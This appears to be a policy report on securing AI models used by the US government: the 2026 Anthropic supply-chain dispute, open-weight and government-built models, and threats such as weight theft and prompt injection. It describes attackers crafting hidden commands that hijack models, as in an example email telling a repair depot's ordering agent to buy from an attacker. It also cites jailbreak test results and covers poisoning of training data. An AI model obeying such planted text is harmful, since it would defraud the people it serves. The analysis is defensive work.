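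The two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits on Claude's use than about the limits themselves. In February a department spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic thought that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out strikes alone. The department did not want any supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Defense officials also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*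 (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

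Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two separate laws. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order 6 March.)

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under one of the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in the case under the other law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The outcomes differ partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

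| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
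| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (California) | Exclusion lawful (D.C. Circuit) |

The department's argument changed during the litigation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned in his risk assessment that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model after delivery, and the government stopped relying on that claim. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a future version, and that the military might not notice because nobody can read a model's weights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, defends the broader concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*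 (2026). He argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what the product will do.

Anthropic replied that the department tests every new version and decides for itself whether to install it. The company had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. It argued that the government was really punishing it for publicly criticizing the department's plans. Its best evidence was an email from 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" about a draft contract with the company.

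Judge Lin agreed with Anthropic. She read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, which a company doesn't commit by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the department had not seriously considered milder measures, and that its own rules required a different official to assess the risk. She concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

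The D.C. Circuit's majority did not consider Anthropic's lack of access after delivery decisive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". These limits had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for, as the CDC had found with the commercial version. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might build in further limits, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority treated the department's failure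 to follow the required procedure before the designation as harmless.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings read the two laws in compatible ways but disagree about why the government acted. The majority reads "manipulate" so broadly that every leading developer would pose a supply chain risk, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic makes a similar objection in its 13 October petition for rehearing. The majority has a partial answer, because the law also requires the department to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less severe measure is reasonably available.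 How much these requirements limit the department depends on how closely judges check its findings.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the petition (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but the government may not enforce the wider ban covering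 civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

### What the removal involved

The department had to remove Claude from each system separately. It used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and defense contractors had built Claude into their own products. One of these companies supplied software that supports military operations. Each system needed a new model or had to operate without one.

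Hegseth's terms suggest he did not think the department could immediately manage without Claude. He told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, but three days later he required it to keep serving the department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that he was demanding continued service while forbidding contractors to use the same model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude also makes little sense if Claude was easy to replace.

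The courts barely slowed the removal. In March, Judge Lin suspended the president's order and the designation under section 3252, but she left the department free to move to other suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

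The department seems to have missed its original deadline, which was 1 September if the 180 days are counted from 5 March. Mondaq reports that the department meant to end everything involving Anthropic by 30 September, and Vincent reported in September that officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Around the start of November, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The spokesperson did not say when the last switch took place or describe the replacements or any problems with them.

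Other models were available by then. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic, and in May the department signed agreements with the developers of Gemini and Grok for the same networks. These three companies' models probably took over most of Claude's work. The department was therefore still arranging for some of the possible replacements during the first two of its six months.

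At least one part of the department, the National Security Agency, was reportedly adding an Anthropic model, Mythos, during the removal. If the spokesperson's statement covers the agency, that use has ended as well. (Even the state of the contracts is unclear. The Clearinghouse has the department cancelling them in March, but the government later argued in California that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.)

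### Civilian agencies that stopped within days

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The president gave his order on a Friday afternoon, and most agencies that stopped using Claude acted within hours. The General Services Administration removed every Anthropic model from USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude for its staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on the following Tuesday. By the end of that week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools.

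These agencies showed how quickly a government can stop using a model, but replacing one is harder. People who used Claude only for chat could switch to another model, as StateChat's users could, or do the job by hand. But the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model, so the quick response stopped the work as well.

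Some of the agencies that moved quickly had not made a final decision to leave. Judge Lin found that Veterans Affairs, Commerce, Health and Human Services, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had taken only interim steps. An agency that expects to get its model back has less reason to rebuild anything, and Anthropic later extended its discounted offer to civilian agencies. Losing an assistant for a few days also matters less to an office that drafts letters than to a military headquarters that uses one during operations.

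A contractor for the Food and Drug Administration had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year, but replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the agency. It made the switch before Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March, less than a month after the president's order. This suggests that a company can move a substantial service within weeks when it has a strong reason to. However, moving one company's service is a much smaller job than replacing Claude across the Defense Department, and the court's description doesn't cover how well the new model worked.

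### How contractors looked for Claude

The chief information officer's order applied to every defense contract, current and future, so contractors had to find out where they used Claude, including uses the department had never asked about. According to Mondaq, the department asked some of them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A firm can't honestly certify that until it has checked its own software and asked its subcontractors about theirs.

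Contractors had difficulty knowing how far to search for Anthropic's products. Hegseth had forbidden all business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no law allowed him to do so. The rules under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Mondaq's lawyers advised that a contractor had no duty to remove or certify anything until a contracting officer told it to in writing. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that firms consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. That may be simpler than proving to an official that an AI coding assistant was never used for military work.

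Trade associations told the California court that the ban had thrown workflows into "disarray" and that some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. They had an interest in making the harm sound large, but one problem they described was real. Contractors had already used Claude to help make products they delivered to the department, and nobody had told them whether these counted as Anthropic products.

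After a theft, contractors could mostly leave alone finished work such as a program that Claude helped write, because the program doesn't pass its inputs to the model. They would need to find only the live uses, such as an assistant that reads incoming email or a coding tool that still opens outside files. Tampering is different, because an altered model might have written flaws into the code. A search after a theft would therefore be narrower than the one in 2026, but contractors would have far less time for it.

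### What an emergency replacement would face

The previous section's estimate was based on the assumption that an agency without a tested spare model needs 60 days to switch. The department gave itself 180 days and apparently took longer. At the same 5% yearly risk of theft, a 180-day switch would triple the expected exposure after discovery, from 3 days a year to 9.

The six-month deadline in some ways overstates the time an emergency replacement would take. Claude kept working, so officials could put off the switch until August while they finished other business. Nobody was attacking the department through the model, and the department's leaders were still negotiating to keep it after ordering its removal. Organizations often use all the time they are given, so the deadline is only a rough guide to how much they need. The department also now has contracts with several developers for its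 classified networks, which it did not have in February.

In other ways, the department's switch was easier than one forced by a theft would be. The department could prepare from at least January 2026, when Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term into all AI contracts, and it could keep using Claude until each replacement was ready. After a theft, the thief's attack might work on any day the model stayed in use. If the theft became public, companies and other governments would be looking for a substitute in the same week, and the remaining developers might not have enough computers to serve them all.

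A theft of model weights would differ from this case mainly because the supplier and the department would be on the same side. Anthropic offered to help the department leave, but it had no reason to develop a version of Claude that the department would accept under its original terms. After a theft, the developer would have a strong reason to produce a changed model. Staff could keep their instructions, connections and contracts, avoiding most of the work of moving to a competitor. But the new version would still need testing, and hurried training might leave the weakness in place. An agency might have to choose between a familiar model that may still be vulnerable and an unfamiliar one from another company.

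The two laws would suit a theft of model weights better than this dispute. A foreign intelligence service with stolen weights is clearly an adversary, and text that hijacks a military assistant subverts the system the assistant runs on. Section 4713 also lets the department act before notifying the supplier if the danger is urgent. But using these laws would exclude the company whose help the department needed, so ordinary contract powers would probably work better.

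Officials could also combine the two approaches of 2026. In the first hours after learning of a theft, they could follow the civilian agencies and switch off every use of the model that both reads text from outsiders and can do serious damage. Uses that handle only internal documents could continue for some weeks while staff tested a replacement. The department could do this quickly only if it already knew which of its systems and its contractors' products belonged in each group.

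## Open-weight models in defense and government

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can study it for months without stealing anything. An agency that runs one therefore has to assume that an attacker already has text that can take control of the model, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm that text can do. The Defense Department and its contractors have still chosen open-weight models for some work, largely because they can run in places where hosted models aren't available.

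### Security without a secret model

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even after the enemy has captured it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. An army that loses its cipher equipment can then issue new keys and keep using the same system. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and still follow it in their designs.

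A language model has no key that an agency could replace after an attack, but Kerckhoffs's principle can still guide the design of the system around it. An agency can restrict, and quickly change, which files the model may open, which tools it may use, who may send it documents and what ordinary software does with its answers. A designer who follows the principle assumes that an adversary has the weights and relies on these restrictions for security.

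Kerckhoffs's principle only warns against depending on secrecy. It gives no reason to think that publishing a design makes it safer, and a system that would be secure if published is no less secure if kept secret. Sellers of open models sometimes confuse the two ideas.

### Llama in American and Chinese hands

Researchers tied to China's military were retraining Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, while Meta's terms still prohibited military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They trained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering and processing intelligence.

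ChatBIT may not have been very capable. The paper claimed that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but didn't define capability or specify whether the tool had been deployed. A Meta vice president called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Meta also said the army's use was unauthorized, but this made little practical difference. RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, points out that people can modify a released model for purposes its developer prohibits, and that the licence is difficult to enforce.

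Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defense users. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named more than a dozen partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Scale AI was retraining it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin (2024) added it to LMText Navigator, which processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. A year later, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) mentioned an Army pilot project to speed up routine repairs. Civilian agencies got easier access the same month, when GSA (2025) added Llama to OneGov. Because Llama is free, GSA did not have to negotiate a price and instead verified that the model met federal requirements.

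Suppliers wrote most of these accounts. The accounts do not give user numbers, and some of the projects may have ended since. They still establish that some organizations working for the American military and others working for the Chinese military have retrained Llama models. The American projects probably used newer versions than Llama 2, ChatBIT's base model, so an attack tuned to Llama 2 might fail on them. However, Chinese researchers can download the newer versions too.

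Meta has since fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic and shifted most of its effort to closed models. In August it released a small open model, which The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls a partial return to openness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, soon. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, below the Muse models. A contractor that built on Llama can keep its model indefinitely, but it may never get a new Llama that fixes the old one's weaknesses.

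### gpt-oss, Nemotron and Reflection

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the release didn't reveal the trade secrets behind OpenAI's closed models, and the documentation doesn't explain how gpt-oss selects which parts of its network process a piece of text. This omission may frustrate competitors, but it hinders attackers much less, because the download has to include the weights that control this selection for the model to run.

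Agencies can use gpt-oss in Amazon's GovCloud, alongside OpenAI's closed GPT models. The start-up EdgeRunner AI has retrained the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, for soldiers' laptops and other devices without a network connection. Carahsoft, which resells technology to the public sector, advertises the retrained model, so an armed service could buy it, but the advertisement is not evidence that any has done so.

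Nvidia's agreement for the Defense Department's classified networks, one of the eight from May 2026, centres on its open Nemotron models, which it designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks (TechSpot). Nvidia is also supplying the models to Palantir, whose software many American agencies use. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir will build custom versions that agencies run on isolated networks, train on their own data and own outright. The source announces a new product, so it can't show how well the arrangement works.

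Reflection AI, another of the eight, had not released any model when it signed. It unveiled one called Beam on 5 October. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time to save computing. A week later, The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* still called it "soon-to-be-released", and according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*, the company planned to publish technical details later in October. For at least five months, the department therefore had an agreement with Reflection for classified work but no public Reflection model to examine.

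South Korea has ties to two of these developers. Kaplan listed it among the allies to which Meta was offering Llama for national security, and in March 2026 the US government brokered a deal for Reflection to help the country develop its own AI. Neither step is a deployment, but if Korean agencies build on Beam, they will share its weaknesses with any Defense Department systems built on it. Anyone will be able to look for those weaknesses without breaking into either government's systems.

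### What agencies gain

In a war, the enemy may destroy a hosted model's data centre or the network connecting to it. Even in peacetime, secrecy rules bar much military work from public networks. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) gives both as reasons for running a model on the soldier's own device.

An open model has to be small to run on a laptop. Meta's new open model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion weights and would normally need over 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes, which suits a good desktop computer, by storing each weight in about four bits. Beam, which its developer compares with the leading open models, has 501 billion weights. At four bits each, they would take up about 250 gigabytes and need a server, so an agency that wants an open model on a laptop has to use a smaller one.

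Agencies can also retrain an open model on secret files without sending them to a developer. They can run any number of attacks against the model themselves and watch its internal calculations, with the same access as someone who had stolen the weights. Inspection has limits, though, because the weights don't come with a list of the training data.

A supplier cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. The Defense Department had a reason to value this after its break with Anthropic, and according to Edwards, it says it is building its systems to prevent lock-in to any one AI vendor. But an open licence would not have helped the civilian agencies that February, because the president ordered them to stop using Claude and could have banned an open model just as easily.

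An agency can also test one version of an open-weight model and keep using it for years. With hosted models, the supplier decides when versions change, and AWS warns customers that a version may be "deprecated, updated, or temporarily unavailable". Cost is a weaker argument for open-weight models. GSA says that free models let agencies build applications more cheaply, but The Daily Upside cites a study of 6,800 tasks in which the cheaper models cost more on a third of the tasks because they took longer and sometimes failed.

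### Whether openness improves security

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". Nvidia argues that independent researchers can find vulnerabilities in an open model that a single organization would miss, and that developers can then refine the model. The first claim is plausible, because a university group with no contract or network access can search Nemotron for hijacking passages with the same tools as an intelligence service. The group also has good reason to publish what it finds.

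An intelligence service that finds a weakness in an open-weight model has every reason to keep it secret. Openness helps defenders only if friendly researchers find most weaknesses first and agencies then act on the findings. Public code does not guarantee early discovery, as the flaw in Log4j went unreported for about eight years. Model weaknesses are also harder for outsiders to fix. Someone who finds a passage that hijacks a model can only show that it works and leave the retraining to the developer, rather than propose a corrected line as is often possible with open software.

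Getting the correction to users is harder still. Suppose a researcher reports a passage that hijacks Nemotron, and Nvidia releases a corrected version a month later. An agency with its own retrained copy on an isolated network has to hear about the release, copy the new file onto that network, repeat its retraining on the new version and test everything again. Until then it runs a model with a published weakness. Nobody has a list of the agencies that need to do this. Microsoft's Exchange customers in 2021 at least had a patch ready to install. The developer can't reach an agency's copy of an open-weight model, which lets the agency freeze a version but also rules out a central repair.

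Tests of how models handle hostile text suggest that the way a developer trains a model matters at least as much as whether its weights are open. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but so is gpt-oss, which was among the American models in the evaluation as a whole, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

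OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss provides a cleaner comparison because the same company trained both the open and closed models. It reports that the open models generally did worse than o4-mini, a closed model, at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both sets of results are from 2025 and cover models that their makers have since replaced. Both tests also used prepared attacks, so a failure rate of 8% in such a test is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often an attacker with the weights would succeed.

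### What a retrained model inherits

Retraining may not give an agency a model that is unfamiliar to attackers. EdgeRunner's paper describes the process in detail. The company turned military documents into 1.6 million questions and answers, trained gpt-oss-20b on them, and compared the result with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on four sets of military questions. Another model graded the answers.

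The paper's title claims "parity" with GPT-5, which is generous. At the medium setting, which the company considers the best balance of accuracy and speed, its model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on 5,000 general military questions, a statistically significant difference. It made 39% more errors on the cyber questions, but with only 142 questions, that difference still counted as a tie. At the highest setting, it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 on questions for combat medics. The company keeps its questions secret and offers to show them to American service members and officials, so outsiders can't check these figures.

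FitzGerald and colleagues wanted the model to learn military facts without losing its general abilities, and in over 40 training runs they found that very small adjustments to the weights worked best. Across six general tests at three settings, the only significant loss was in school mathematics at the lowest setting. The method matters more for security than the scores do, because a model that keeps its old abilities so well has probably kept many of its old weaknesses too. The training records cover facts from manuals and include no obvious practice in ignoring commands hidden in a document. An attacker could download gpt-oss-20b, find passages that hijack it and try them on the military version, where they might still work.

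It is unknown how many would still work. The RoBERTa experiments suggest that models may not fail in similar ways even when the adjustments between them are small, and none of EdgeRunner's military or general test sets measures resistance to planted commands. The company could find out by running the kind of test suggested earlier for Claude Gov.

Retraining also creates new weights that can be stolen. Nvidia says the weights of an agency's customized model "encode their operational knowledge". A thief would have the exact model in use and could query it for traces of the secret files it was trained on. The agency therefore has to guard its weights much as a closed developer does, possibly with less experience. The risk is greatest on portable devices, because every laptop that runs the model holds a full copy. If an enemy captures one and gets past its encryption, every unit using the same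 version is exposed.

### One parts desk, two models

If an army repair depot uses a model to read suppliers' emails and order spare parts, an attacker can easily send it an email with a hidden command, such as an instruction to buy from a company the attacker controls.

In its first design, the depot uses an open model and assumes that attackers have practiced on it. The model that reads the emails fills in a form with the part, quantity, price and supplier, but it can't place orders. An ordinary program that doesn't interpret the emails rejects suppliers that aren't on the depot's list and sends any order above $2,000 to a clerk. The depot also tests each new version by attacking it before installing it, logs every form, and keeps a procedure for ordering by hand.

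In the second design, the depot uses a closed model that ignored nearly every hidden command in testing, so it lets the model place orders of up to $50,000 directly. The depot relies on the provider to filter out attacks and to notice anyone probing the public service for weaknesses. Then someone copies the model's weights without the developer's knowledge. The thief practices attacks on private machines, where the provider can't see them, and keeps trying new wordings in the hope that the filter will miss one.

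The table shows the average total loss from ten malicious emails. It assumes that each email has a 2% chance of success against a closed model whose weights are secret and an 80% chance once the attacker can practice on a copy of the model, and that each success costs the full order limit. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Design | Weights secret | Attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
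| Model orders directly, up to $50,000 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Form, supplier list and $2,000 limit | $400 | $16,000 |

The theft raises the expected loss from the closed model without limits from $10,000 to $400,000, although nothing at the depot has changed and every test it ran is still on file. Before the theft, a manager would reasonably have concluded that the closed model was safer and that the form and the clerk were a waste of time, because the expected loss from the open model with limits was $16,000.

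The best result in the table comes from using a closed model with the restrictions designed for an open one. Closed models allow this, but the obstacle is the staff time it takes each day. If 30 orders a day exceed the limit and each takes a clerk five minutes, the depot spends two and a half hours a day guarding against a theft that may never happen. Offices with an open model will find it harder to justify skipping that work, but some surely will skip it, and they face the $400,000 figure from the first day.

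The closed model does have an advantage once somebody notices a false order, because its provider writes the filter and repairs the model. The depot with the open model has to write its own filter and find or train a replacement, so it needs staff who can do this.

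## Models built by or only for governments

The repair depot could use an open model, which attackers can download, or a closed one, which they might steal. Either way, attackers could get a copy without breaking into anything the army owns. A government might avoid this by using a model that nobody else has. As of December 2026, no government appears to have shown publicly that it has such a model as capable as the leading commercial ones. An intelligence service could have one secretly, but it would have to hide a very large number of chips and the specialists who run them.

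The term "government model" covers four arrangements. A developer can train its commercial model further for official users, as Anthropic very likely did with Claude Gov, or train a separate model from scratch for one government. A state laboratory can train its own model, or public institutions can train a national model and publish its weights. Further training probably leaves many of the commercial model's weaknesses in place, and anyone can download published weights. Only a developer's separate model or an unpublished laboratory model would give a government weights that a thief couldn't get elsewhere.

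### Training on classified data

The closest known equivalent to a vendor's model built for one government is a Defense Department plan from March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would create military versions of their models by training copies on classified data in an accredited data centre. Their models could already read classified documents but not learn from them. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

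This is still further training, because it starts from a copy of a commercial model. The account of the plan includes no size, budget or test results. The "military-tuned" models that officials mentioned in September may have resulted from this plan, though a developer can also tune a model on unclassified manuals. Theft of the model could also expose some of what it had learned from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, as with any model retrained on secret files.

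No vendor is publicly known to have trained a separate base model for only one government. Doing so would mean repeating the vendor's largest expense for a single customer.

### The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission seems a more likely source of a government-built rival to the commercial models. The White House announced it in November 2025 and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Energy Department leads it and can draw on 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers.

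So far, however, the Genesis Mission relies heavily on commercial models. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* (April 2026) describes agents, built "atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", that develop hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway where researchers pick a model and start work without waiting for procurement. In July the department promised 278 teams from 342 institutions access to the platform. In October, Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) names Reflection as another model provider for the laboratories.

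The laboratories train their own models for fields such as chemistry and materials. Many of these are predictors that replace slow simulations. If a predictor takes in only numbers, such as an alloy's composition, text written by a thief can't hijack it. But the agent that reads the scientific papers and operates the tools runs on a shared commercial model, so hostile text would reach that model.

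The department is also sponsoring a new language model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI, a small American developer, finds the computers and trains the model, while the laboratories supply scientific data, set the tasks and judge the results, according to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the model's size or cost. Arcee built an earlier model with 400 billion weights for about $20 million (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). The company and the department are developing Genesis-Science-1 for a government programme, but it won't be exclusive to the government, because they intend to publish the weights.

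Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the usual reasons for open weights, control and independence from an outside service, and does not list protection from theft among them. The plan still suits a model that attackers can study, because people must approve decisions about safety and security, and the model won't get "blanket access" to the department's systems.

The programme may be more open to tampering because it invites universities, companies and other organizations to contribute training data (Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Arcee lists five stages of review, from scientific fit to final selection, and none is named as a search for malicious data. Its original timetable set the deadline for delivering the first data two weeks after the deadline for applying to supply it.

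### AuroraGPT, a laboratory's own model

Argonne, near Chicago, has also trained a language model itself. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described an early plan for a model with a trillion weights, to be trained on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* names the model AuroraGPT-7B-2T, which has seven billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens of text. Argonne calls the work a pilot project, pays for it from internal research funds, and hopes to build a series of increasingly powerful models (Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*).

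AuroraGPT exists mainly so that scientists can learn how to build such models, and none of these accounts mentions a government office using it for daily work. They also include no comparison with leading commercial models, but the amount of computation used in training gives an idea of its scale. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For AuroraGPT, the result is about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly an eightieth of what the largest Swiss national model took.

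### Switzerland's Apertus

The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne (ETH and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus models in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team also published the code, intermediate versions and the data preparation scripts, which developers of open-weight models often keep to themselves.

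The final run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). There seems to be no official price, but SwissCommunity's *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* quotes a critic on LinkedIn who put it at ten million Swiss francs. That is plausible for the computing alone, since 6 million hours at an assumed $2 each would cost $12 million.

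Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim that Apertus scores close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, a much lower standard than the commercial frontier. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and audio. On its release, one of the project's leaders said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026)).

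Apertus does have government users. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company retrained the smaller version of Apertus to translate documents for the canton of Ticino. AI Singapore based one of its own models on Apertus because it could see what data Apertus was trained on (Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The Swiss firm Liip runs two versions of ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot about the city of Zurich. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the open-source version switched to Apertus 1.5 within a day of the model's release. But Liip still relies on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for the main version.

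### The AI Now Institute's argument

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models. They are mainly concerned with models that help armed forces gather intelligence and choose targets. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, and Whittaker is at the messaging service Signal.

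They also argue that an adversary who uses the same commercial models could find and track people, because developers train these models on web text that contains information about private citizens. No known method reliably stops a trained model from revealing such data, so they want developers to keep it out of the training set.

They also argue that commercial models lack traceability. Military and safety-critical engineering requires a record of everything that goes into a system, so its owners can check that nobody has compromised it. Nobody can fully document the web pages behind a commercial model, or the many workers who rated its answers during training. An attacker could plant text on those pages, or take a job as a rater and give misleading ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities"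 and did not recommend them for operational use. The Defense Department has since adopted such models and now runs them on classified networks as well.

These are good arguments about privacy and tampering, but they apply less to theft. Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in arguing that debates about withholding weights are futile because attackers can already extract a model's parameters through the ordinary service. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies they cite, recovered only a single layer of the models it attacked, and a thief needs all the layers to run the model in private.

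They also write that it is always possible to construct attacks that work on every existing model. If that were literally true, separate weights would not protect an army from hostile text. But attack prompts succeed much more often on some models than on others, so separate weights should still make a thief's work harder.

They conclude that governments should assess whether military-only models are feasible, but warn that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak training data through their answers.

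### What an exclusive model would change for a thief

Someone who stole the commercial model's weights would not have the government's own model. The stolen copy might still be of some use, because a government model trained on similar public text with similar methods would probably share some of the commercial model's weaknesses.

An exclusive model would also need fewer copies. If each site carries the 1% annual risk assumed earlier, keeping the weights at two sites instead of five would lower the combined annual risk from 4.9% to 2%. As with Claude Gov, attackers would have no public version to practice on.

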